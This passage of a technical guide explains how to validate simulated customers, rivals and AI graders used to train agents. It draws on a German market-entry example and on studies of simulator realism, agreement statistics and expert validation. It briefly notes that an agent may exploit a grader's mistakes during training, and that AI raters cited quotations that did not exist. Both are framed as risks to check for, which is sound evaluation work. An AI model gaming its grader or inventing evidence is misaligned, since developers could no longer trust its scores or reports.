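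They combined the results into the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores describe behaviour, and each is itself an average over several measured habits. If a habit appears at rate *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate

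100 × (1 − Σ wᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|)

where wᵢ is the share of tasks in group *i*, and sᵢ and hᵢ are the success rates with simulated customers and with people. The last score falls as the model's ratings of conversations move away from people's ratings.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index. The human figures measure how closely the three human groups matched one another, so they are a realistic upper limit.

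| Part of the index | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much customers reveal, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
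| Ratings | Opinions of the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, first gave details that didn't work, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o supplied everything in full sentences, named the item and the refund method, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to it anyway.

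Cooperative customers make the agent's job much easier, because it doesn't have to find out what they left unsaid, notice that it has misunderstood, or calm them down. Training only with such customers does little to teach the agent these skills.

Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

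The index is a useful summary, but a developer shouldn't choose a simulator by it alone. All six parts count equally, although an agent's success may depend far more on when customers reveal information than on whether they use dashes (one of the habits in the style score). The behavioural scores also compare averages, so a simulator whose customers are all moderately impatient could score well even when real customers are either calm or furious. For the German distributor, the developer would want separate scores for how often he rejects an offer, bluffs or leaves.

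### Customers who can leave

The participants in that study were crowd workers playing roles. A worker told to return an air purifier doesn't own one and won't lose money if the return fails. They also can't decide that the return isn't worth the trouble, as a real customer might.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used real decisions from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator a real conversation up to some point, asked it for the customer's next message, and compared that with what the customer actually wrote. The same AI model classified both messages.

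The simulator imitated eventual buyers well but made eventual non-buyers far too interested. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9%, while simulated ones resisted in 13.5% and seemed to be considering a purchase in 40.1%. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?" The gap was largest after a sales pitch, when real customers considered buying 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. An agent that trained with the simulated customers would therefore learn to pitch too often.

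Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its customers then looked realistic on average, but only because errors cancelled out. The non-buyers were nearly right, while the buyers had become too resistant. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this. These results come from one unusual market. An AI model classified the messages, though a classifier from a different developer produced the same pattern.

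A simulated distributor could easily have this defect. To test for it, the developer could take real negotiations that failed, stop each one before the end, and see how often the simulated distributor keeps talking when the real one had already lost interest.

### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

Real people also differ from one another, so a simulated customer can match some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues gave 18 retail tasks from τ-bench to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. The average gap between success rates with simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

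The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The difference was larger among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%), although only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. A simulator that produces only one kind of customer would not reveal these differences. Among younger participants, the gap between simulation and reality was also larger for Indians (18.9 points) than for Standard American English speakers (13.0).

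Part of the overall gap may be an artefact of sorting tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, as Seshadri and colleagues did. A task on which the agent was unlucky five times would land in the hardest group, and people would then seem to do surprisingly well on it. This can't explain the differences between groups of speakers, because all the groups drew from the same tasks.

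The 9-point difference between simulators mentioned earlier also comes from this study. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

The causes of failure also differed. In a sample of failed conversations, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of those with simulated customers and 24% of those with human customers. Human customers more often misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. A developer who relied on the simulation would work on the agent's mistakes and might never train it to recover from customers' mistakes.

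### Rivals, institutions and rare events

Other firms react to an agent's strategy decisions, whereas a refund policy in customer service stays the same whatever the agent does. If Cirrus Sleep cuts its prices in Germany, a rival may cut its own, and a simulation based on the rival's past prices won't reproduce that response.

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight companies, each run by a different AI model, into one market for 500 simulated days. To measure a model's effect on the others, they replaced it with a fixed rule, kept the other seven in place and ran the market again. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the rule did, but the market as a whole earned $90,000 less, probably because Sol took sales from its rivals. GPT-6 Astra raised both its own earnings and the market's.

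They also checked how much these results depended on the set-up. When they compared each model with a company that made no new decisions, instead of with the fixed rule, the effect on the whole market kept its direction for seven of the eight models. Effects on particular rivals were much less stable, and only 4 of 56 held up reasonably well across repeated runs. This is a problem for a strategist, who usually wants to know what a particular rival will do. Even a stable effect only describes how these AI models respond to one another, and pillow manufacturers may respond differently.

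Institutions also respond. Siddiqui and Perera report that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that an AI voice bot would replace 45 jobs. The staff union reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed its decision in August. Siddiqui and Perera's simulator tracks waiting times, abandoned calls, handling times, repeat calls and staff costs, so it could show the extra calls but not the union's campaign. For Germany, the developer should at least ask which regulators, banks, unions and large retailers could stop the plan, and give each some way to act in the simulation.

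Rare events are hard to include at a realistic frequency. Suppose the distributor has a 1% chance each year of going bankrupt while holding Cirrus Sleep's stock. A group of sixteen three-year attempts covers 48 simulated years, and the chance that none of them includes a bankruptcy is 62%. In most groups, therefore, an agent that skips the credit check saves time and loses nothing.

The developer can make bankruptcies more common, but has to correct for this or the agent will learn to be far too cautious. If bankruptcies occur in half of all attempts instead of the realistic 3%, each attempt with a bankruptcy should get a weight of 0.06 (3% divided by 50%) in the average reward, and each attempt without one a weight of 1.94. The true chance is often unknown and hard to estimate from history. If it were 5% a year, there would still be a 21% chance of seeing no bankruptcy in 30 years.

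### Several simulators, none known to be right

When nobody knows which account of the German market is right, a developer can build a simulator for each of several accounts and test the agent in all of them. Suppose the chance of strong demand is 70% in one simulator, 50% in another and 20% in a third. The average profits are the same as before, but the last column now shows the most profit each choice could lose compared with the best choice in the same simulator.

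| Recommendation | Simulator A (70%) | Simulator B (50%) | Simulator C (20%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Buy a brand | 4.6 | 1.0 | −4.4 | 4.8 |
| Wait | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The distributor is the best option in only one simulator but is close to the best option in the others. A board that cared only about the worst case would wait, since waiting earns at least 0.4 in every simulator. Averaging the three columns would also favour the distributor, but it treats the simulators as equally likely to be right, which is another assumption to defend.

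This works only if the simulators differ in ways that matter. Three AI models that play the distributor from the same instructions are likely to share faults. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent's work too easy, so a result that held across all of them could still be wrong about people. A better set would include one distributor who wants a long partnership, one who is also talking to a rival, and one who is short of cash, each based on a different expert's account or on different records.

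The developer can also train the agent in some simulators and test it in others. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine simulated users that were new to both groups. This is good evidence that the better agents hadn't just learned one simulator's quirks. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for agents, points out that researchers often judge simulated users against other simulated users or by an AI model's scores, and rarely compare them with real people.

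When simulators disagree, the developer can see which facts to collect. If the agent's plan succeeds with a patient simulated distributor but fails with one who has another offer, the developer should find out how often German distributors negotiate with several suppliers at once. Twenty interviews might answer that, and would probably improve the environment more than adding twenty simulators.

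## Testing the grader

Suppose the simulated distributor now bargains much as real distributors do. The agent negotiates with him and writes its recommendation to the board of Cirrus Sleep, and an AI grader scores it 0.7. Before training on that score, a developer should check whether the grader would give the same recommendation 0.7 again, whether strategists would score it similarly, and whether the strategists' scores would be correct.

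A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. Caban describes a program that accepts any answer about the capital of France if it contains the word "Paris". The program gives the same answer the same score every time, but it gives full marks to "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". A grader can also be consistent and match the experts' scores but still be wrong, because it shares their mistake. If the strategists believe that German shops insist on long contracts, and the grader learned the same from the same textbooks, their scores will match whether or not this is true.

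A grader's consistent errors can do more harm in training than its random ones, because they reward the same bad behavior every time, while random errors partly cancel out over thousands of attempts.

### Rigid, semi-rigid and free judging

Wargamers have worked on this problem for two centuries, because a wargame has no answer key either and somebody has to decide what each move achieves. Players of the early Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel looked up results in tables and rolled dice. According to Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, methods that relied on the game director's judgement became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. Epstein takes three methods from a US Naval War College handbook and matches each to a way of grading AI:

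| Method | What decides the result in a wargame | Equivalent for a market-entry recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed rules and data | A program applies a fixed scoring rule |
| Semi-rigid | Fixed rules, but the referee can change the result | An AI grader adjusts a score that the rules produced |
| Free | The referee's professional judgement | An AI grader chooses the score |

A grader that reads a rubric and then picks a score might seem semi-rigid, but Epstein considers this common set-up closest to free judging.

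Refereeing a wargame by rigid rules requires a well-understood subject. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2011) points out that physics and the statistics of past battles limit what can happen in a traditional battle, but nobody has comparable rules for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. The referees, or adjudicators, then have to decide what could happen, what does happen and what the players learn about it, although they know no more about such a war than the players do. Downes-Martin concludes that the adjudicators are the game's dominant players and that analysts should study their decisions as they do everyone else's. He argues that if adjudicators have better advisers, those advisers should be players.

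Downes-Martin bases this argument on psychology research and experience, and did not measure how much adjudicators influence results. But it fits the German case uncomfortably well if one AI model decides how shoppers respond to a price and another scores the recommendation.

### Running the same judge twice

Epstein measured how much an AI judge's rulings vary under these methods. He took 378 actions from nine scripted games about AI agents that broke into another company's servers. In these games, a player states the odds that an action will work, and the judge sets a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. Epstein kept the original dice rolls, so any change in an outcome came from the judge.

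In one example, the player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the difficulty at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein then ran the same judges on the same actions again. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

| Judge | Adjusting a rulebook value | Ruling freely |
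|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Consistency may therefore depend more on how much freedom the judge has than on which model it is.

Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Two graders could also give the same average reward while favouring different attempts, and GRPO learns from the differences between attempts. The judges could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The amount of disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would change.

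The experiment measures the stability of the rulings, not their correctness, because nobody knows which were right. Unsurprisingly, a judge varies less when it starts from a number in a rulebook. All nine games used one scenario, and Epstein founded the consultancy that makes the exercise. He has not tested whether the results hold for rubric grading.

Rubric graders' verdicts do vary, though. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of a medical test, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) report that 7.3% of verdicts change through regrading alone. A developer can limit the effect on scores by having a program score whatever it can. As Epstein notes, if the AI judge controls 15% of a score, replacing the judge can move that score by at most 15%.

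### High agreement and low kappa

Comparing a grader with experts requires some care, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Suppose a strategist and an AI grader each check 100 recommendations for invented market figures:

| | Strategist finds none | Strategist finds some | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader finds none** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| **Grader finds some** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
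| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 91 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But the grader caught only one of the six recommendations in which the strategist found invented figures. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.91. The chance agreement pₑ is the probability that both would find nothing or both would find something if their verdicts were unrelated, which is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896. Kappa is therefore 0.014 / 0.104, or about 0.13. A grader that never reported an invented figure would have a higher raw agreement, 94%, but a kappa of 0.

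Two recent graders show the same effect with real ratings. In *VADE* (2026), a system that builds agent tasks from professional sources, an AI judge and human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of 632 items, with a kappa of 0.77. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, agreement was 96.2% and kappa was 0.91. Most of the difference in kappa comes from the pass rates. The *VADE* judge passed 93% of items, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement, compared with 58% for *MKA*.

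Agreement on single items also overstates agreement on whole pieces of work. An answer in *VADE* passes only if every item passes, so one disputed item can change the verdict. Agreement on the 60 whole answers was 81.7%, with a kappa of 0.63. A developer should measure agreement on the score used as the reward.

### Which statistic to use

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who both put every item into categories such as pass and fail. If the categories have an order, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. This can change the result a great deal. In *RECITE* (2026), which compared an AI judge with ten domain experts, the judge's weighted kappa was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4, but its kappa was only 0.29 when it had to choose between acceptable and unacceptable.

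Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It allows any number of raters, missing ratings and several kinds of scale:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It would suit a panel of eight strategists in which each rates only some of the recommendations. (Fleiss' kappa is an alternative when every item gets the same number of ratings in unordered categories.)

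For scores on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, Caban recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. The version that measures absolute agreement is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Suppose a strategist gives three recommendations 20, 40 and 60, and the grader gives them 50, 70 and 90. The ordinary correlation would be 1, but the ICC is only 0.47 because the grader's scores are all 30 points higher. That difference would matter to a company that wants to know how good the agent is, but not for training with GRPO, where either set of scores would have the same effect. So the right statistic depends on the purpose of the score as well as on the number of raters.

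Caban treats an alpha of 0.67 as the minimum for exploratory work and proposes 0.80 for decisions about releasing a model. These limits are conventions, and no calculation shows that a grader at 0.79 is unsafe. His advice on very low alphas is more persuasive. In one study he cites, three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health with an alpha of −0.203, which means their agreement was worse than chance. Caban argues for defining more clearly what the raters are judging rather than accepting a lower limit.

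Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, published between 2022 and 2026, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to cover known problems, and five of them had no ratings to check, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. Three AI models read the same papers, and their answers about which measure each paper reported largely matched his (alpha 0.83). He also claims that about 80% of the papers used the wrong measure, reported it incompletely or gave none, but this is less secure because the alpha among the four raters was only 0.55 on that judgement.

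### How well experts agree with one another

A grader's agreement with experts means little unless we know how well the experts agree with each other. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI answers to health questions, has unusually good data on this. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a particular criterion. Physicians judging the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

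The original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, 55% to 75% of the time in both cases. Its macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 averages two scores, one for finding criteria that a response meets and one for finding those it doesn't, so a grader can't do well by passing everything. The grader in the invented-figures table would get 0.95 and 0.18, for a macro F1 of 0.57. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

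Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at why physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain, so real medical uncertainty made almost no difference. This supports filling gaps in the scenario first, but such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation, and differences in how strict the physicians were also explained little. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular response and criterion in ways the researchers could not predict.

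Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested work closer to a strategist's. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks, and other professionals compared the AI's finished work with a human expert's, which took over an hour per comparison. A score of 1 means that the rater preferred the AI's work, 0 the human's, and 0.5 a tie. If two raters give H and A, their agreement is

1 − |H − A|

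In October 2025, average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and the automated grader. Neither figure is adjusted for chance agreement, and a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output.

*MKA* later used the same basic measure and reported 96.2% agreement between the grader and humans, and 99.8% between humans. Better graders may account for some of the difference, but a more likely reason is that graders in *MKA* check facts, such as whether a calculated value is correct. Business analysis is much less settled. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7%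 for scores from two humans.

A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. Suppose two strategists each pick the better of two recommendations 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a perfect grader would agree with each of them in 80%. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The difference may be luck, since there were only ten pairs of research reports. Even if it isn't, the agreement figures don't show whether the judge avoided individual experts' mistakes or shared a preference that most of them had, such as a taste for polished writing.

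### When the experts are wrong

In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three people with a background in the subject graded 20 statements and agreed unanimously on only three of them. Their intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between graders, was 0.367. Yet the automated grader's ranking of answers closely followed the average human score (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.72), and the researchers took this as support for the grader. This shows that the grader tracks average opinion, but somebody has to check the statutes and court decisions to find out whether that opinion is right.

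Even careful experts can write criteria that are wrong for the country where they are used. Hisada and colleagues found that many HealthBench criteria assume a particular country's drugs and health services. In one case about cough syrup, changing only the drug's name would have left a criterion that penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. When the researchers adapted the criteria to Japan, 17.7% of the verdicts on the changed criteria reversed, although the ranking of 18 models stayed much the same. If American strategists write the criteria for selling pillows in Germany, a second panel of Americans may not catch their mistakes.

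Adding more AI models doesn't solve this. Epstein reports that eight AI systems answered a question wrongly in his separate test on Australian clinical policy, and that an AI auditor checking the answer key agreed with them rather than with the official source.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, sets a stricter requirement than agreement. It holds that a grader must apply a stated standard and justify its result. A justification is useful for grading strategy recommendations because reviewers can check whether it misreads the accounts, even if they can't say which recommendation is best. They need to check, because in Caban's survey 8–10% of the quotations that AI raters gave as evidence did not appear in the papers they were rating. A program can catch such errors by searching the agent's recommendation for each passage that the grader quotes.

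### A procedure for testing a grader

The developer should begin with a sample of the agent's own work. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, compared an AI judge with five human reviewers. Measured against one expert's grades, the judge was good enough to replace a reviewer on solutions written by people, but not on those written by AI. If the true agreement is 80%, increasing the sample from 50 recommendations to 200 reduces the margin of error from about 11 percentage points to 5.5. The sample should include extra examples of rare but serious faults, such as invented figures, and the developer should report results for these separately.

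Two strategists who did not write the rubric then rate every item, without seeing each other's ratings or the grader's. Asking them to approve the grader's scores instead would be much too easy a test. In the business study, experts called the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time, even though their own scores often differed from the grader's by more than ten points.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how to do the blind rating well. Three senior physicians independently judged 159 responses. The researchers scored each physician against the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. They accepted the grader if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second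 condition is a weakness because a smaller sample widens the interval, making the grader easier to accept. A developer should fix the sample size and a minimum score beforehand.

The next step is to run the grader again on the same sample with the same settings. The developer should report how many verdicts change and, for GRPO, how often the ranking of attempts within a group changes. If the ranking changes a lot, it may help to compute part of the score with a program or to average the scores from several runs.

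A second grader should come from a different developer's model family, since related models may share preferences. Its main use is to find questionable verdicts, and averaging its scores with the first grader's won't necessarily help. Caban cites a study in which a panel of three models had a kappa of 0.43 with human raters, while a single model reached 0.57. The developer also needs to record refusals, because leaving them out would make a grader look more dependable than it is. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used graders from two developers, and one of them declined to score 12 of the sampled responses.

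Finally, experts review the disagreements. They see the reasons for each verdict but not whether it came from an AI. They may find that the scenario lacks a fact, that a criterion is vague, that the grader misread the recommendation, or that a strategist made a mistake. They should also check a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed, using contracts, accounts and official sources where possible, because errors that everyone made appear only in those cases. If they find no errors in 60 such cases, the true error rate among agreed verdicts is probably below 5%. The developer should repeat the whole test during training, since the agent's work will change and the agent may begin to exploit the grader's mistakes.

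## Comparing the simulation with real experts' performance

An AI grader can match strategists' scores for a written recommendation even if no real distributor would have agreed to the deal it is based on. To check the whole environment, the developer has to involve experts. The easiest way is to show them the simulation and ask whether it looks right. The most convincing way is to find out whether people who do well in the simulation also do well in their real jobs, which can take years.

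### Experts watch the simulation

The developer might show eight strategists recorded negotiations with the German distributor and ask whether he behaves like distributors they have known. This is called face validation. Goerger's *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* describes it as the most common way to validate simulated human behaviour for the US military, although the experts seldom received training in it.

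In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004) tested how well experts assess simulated soldiers. They showed 182 infantry officers a map on which computer-controlled soldiers attacked and defended a village of 28 buildings. The officers had experience of urban warfare and knew the village, which is an Army training site. They answered 159 questions on a checklist adapted from the one the Army uses to assess real squads. Some officers used a seven-point scale, some used a five-point scale, and some could answer only "go" or "no-go". The researchers also told some officers that the soldiers on the map were real.

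They then looked for four kinds of bias in the answers:

| Bias | Sign of it in an officer's answers | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No definite verdict on at least 20% of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring | Kept to an early verdict in over 90% of later answers, despite contrary evidence | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation | Overall verdict did not follow from the verdicts on the parts | 55 (30%) |
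| Contrast | Became much harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

At least one of these biases appeared in the answers of 97 officers (53%). When the researchers excluded these officers, the remaining officers' answers were about twice as close to the researchers' answer key. The average rating for the realism of individual soldiers also rose from 0.64 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pass mark was about 0.67, so the simulation passed on this question only when the biased officers were excluded.

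A developer should be wary of excluding experts in this way. One officer answered only 16 of the 159 questions, saying the simulation did not show enough for him to judge. He counted as biased, but he may have been right, and a developer needs to hear such complaints. Removing half a panel is also tempting when it turns a fail into a pass. The developer should therefore write the rules for excluding experts before seeing any ratings, and report the result with and without those experts.

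Officers who could answer only "go" or "no-go" were more consistent and accurate about whole tasks and scenarios, while the seven-point scale worked better for the small steps within a task. In his dissertation on this research, *Validating computational human behavior models*, Goerger (2004) concludes that a suitable scale can reduce the effects of bias. Goerger and colleagues also recommend training experts with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, describing what each point on the scale means, and using software that warns experts when their overall verdict contradicts their detailed ones. These recommendations are sensible, but the researchers did not test them.

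Campbell and Bolton (2005) report in *Validating Human Behavior Representations* that psychologists regard expert opinion of this kind as the weakest evidence of validity. They still think it is worth collecting, because it can identify particular things to fix. They advise asking every expert the same questions, including some who did not help build the model, and collecting all the answers before anyone compares them. They advise against the method the military calls BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

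These opinions concern appearances, however carefully the developer collects them. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, compare relying on superficial appearances to judging a car's speed by its colour. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, a review of 24 publications, notes that a surgical simulator can reproduce anatomy accurately even when there is no evidence that its scores are reliable. Similarly, the German distributor might use the right jargon and complain about the right things but agree to terms that would ruin him.

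### Telling real behaviour from simulated

A harder test is to mix transcripts of real and simulated negotiations, remove the names, and ask strategists which are real. Goerger notes that people often equate face validation with a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. But in face validation, the expert usually knows they are inspecting a simulation and has no real example to compare it with.

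Suppose a strategist sorts 100 transcripts, half of them real, into real and simulated. If she gets 80 right, she can tell the simulated distributor from a real one, and the developer should ask her how. The difference may be trivial, such as perfect spelling, or important, such as never going silent for a week. If she gets 50 right, she did no better than guessing, but the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from about 40% to 60%, so she may still be able to detect some difference.

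She may also fail because she doesn't know distributors well. The developer can check this by adding some transcripts with a deliberate fault, such as a distributor who accepts every first offer. If she thinks those are real too, her other answers are weak evidence of the simulation's realism.

A simulation can pass this test because each transcript is believable, yet still have an unrealistic mix of transcripts. Chen's simulated matchmaking customers would probably have fooled many salespeople, even though too many of the customers seemed keen to buy. The test also covers only situations for which real transcripts exist.

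### Experts take the agent's place

In 1999, researchers who worked on simulated soldiers proposed having an expert play the scenario in the simulated environment, under the same conditions as the model, and comparing what the two did. The expert behaves normally and does not have to rate anything, so many of the biases that Goerger and colleagues found don't arise.

The German scenario allows two comparisons with real experts. A real distributor can take the place of the simulated one and respond to the same offers, which tests whether the simulated distributor responds realistically. A strategist can also take the agent's place, with the same files, colleagues and deadline, which tests whether the environment lets a competent person do the job and rewards her for it.

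The developer learns much more if the strategist explains her choices as she plays. Cook and Hatala count such think-aloud sessions as evidence of "response process", meaning how well a recorded score reflects what the person did. A strategist with a low score might explain that she asked the simulated sales director about returned pillows and got an invented answer, or that she accepted the distributor's terms because she could tell that the simulation contained no other distributor. Neither problem would be obvious from a recording. A high score can also need explaining, for example if she guessed what the rubric rewarded and wrote that instead of what she would tell a client.

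A comparison can be unfair even when experts and agents work under the same conditions. An agent can read hundreds of documents in minutes, while a strategist who has one afternoon must choose a few to read. She may also need several hours to learn the software. The developer should give experts time to practise and run some sessions without a time limit to see how much of any performance gap comes from reading speed.

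The strategist's explanations show why she made each choice and whether the simulation gave her a fair chance to make a better one, but they do not show that she chose well.

### Showing that two kinds of behaviour are alike

An ordinary significance test cannot show that real and simulated distributors respond alike to the same offers. The test assumes that there is no difference and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small study will usually produce too little evidence to reject it, so a developer could make any simulation appear realistic by testing very few people.

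Campbell and Bolton warn against treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equivalence. Goerger and colleagues, for example, found that telling officers the soldiers were real had no significant effect on how many officers showed bias. They concluded that the Army's checklist was as valid for simulated soldiers as for real ones. That may be true, but their result doesn't establish it.

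Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The developer first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and looks for evidence that it lies within the margin:

−δ < μ_A − μ_B < δ

where μ_A and μ_B are the two averages. In the usual version, the developer can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin.

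Suppose real distributors reject the first offer in 60% of negotiations, simulated distributors reject it in 55%, and the developer has set a margin of 10 percentage points.

| Negotiations of each kind | 90% interval for the gap | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −11 to 21 points | No significant difference | Equivalence not shown |
| 1,000 | 1 to 9 points | Significant difference | Equivalent |

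With 50 negotiations of each kind, the test detects no significant difference, but the true gap could be as large as 21 points. With 1,000 of each, there is clearly a difference that is too small to matter. But few developers could arrange 1,000 negotiations with real distributors. With 100 of each, the same figures would show only that the gap is smaller than about 17 points, and the developer would have to decide whether that is good enough for training.

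Dutch researchers used this method in 2019 to validate simulated enemy fighter pilots. Professionals had written four sets of opponents for training, and a machine-learning program had assembled four more from parts of those. Seventeen current and former air force pilots fought the opponents in a four-cockpit simulator without knowing who or what had designed them. Five weapons instructors then watched ten recordings each and rated the opponents on nine questions about challenge, awareness and realism.

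The ratings were equivalent on six of the nine questions, including whether the opponents flew realistically and behaved intelligently. The machine-made opponents scored significantly higher on how often they came close enough to be a threat and how often they reacted to the range of the pilots' weapons. On the remaining question, the ratings were neither equivalent nor significantly different.

This design is better than asking instructors whether the new opponents looked realistic, because it gave them something to compare the opponents with. But the comparison was with other simulated opponents, which professionals had built, so any fault in those would have counted in favour of a machine-made opponent that shared it. The margin is also debatable, because the researchers calculated it from the spread and number of the ratings. Fewer ratings or more disagreement would have widened the margin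 and made the test easier to pass. For the German distributor, it would be better to base the margin on how large a difference would change what the agent learns.

Equivalence on data that the developer has already used to adjust the simulation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Campbell and Bolton explain that a flexible model can reproduce the chance features of one data set and then fail on the next. They recommend having the model predict people's behaviour in new conditions before its developers see any data from those conditions. For example, the developer could tune the simulated distributor on negotiations about price, record its response to a demand for exclusive rights, and only then put the same demand to real distributors.

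### Wargames with human and AI players

Wargames offer the closest published comparisons to strategy work. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts formed 48 teams that advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They first decided how the navy could use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the teams planned a response. Three AI models, all long out of date, each simulated whole teams playing the same game, including their discussions.

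Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" here means no statistically significant difference, which is the kind of evidence Campbell and Bolton warn about. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a rough calculation suggests that a gap of up to 18 percentage points in how often a common action was chosen could go undetected. The count also gives every action equal weight, although firing on a ship matters more than gathering intelligence.

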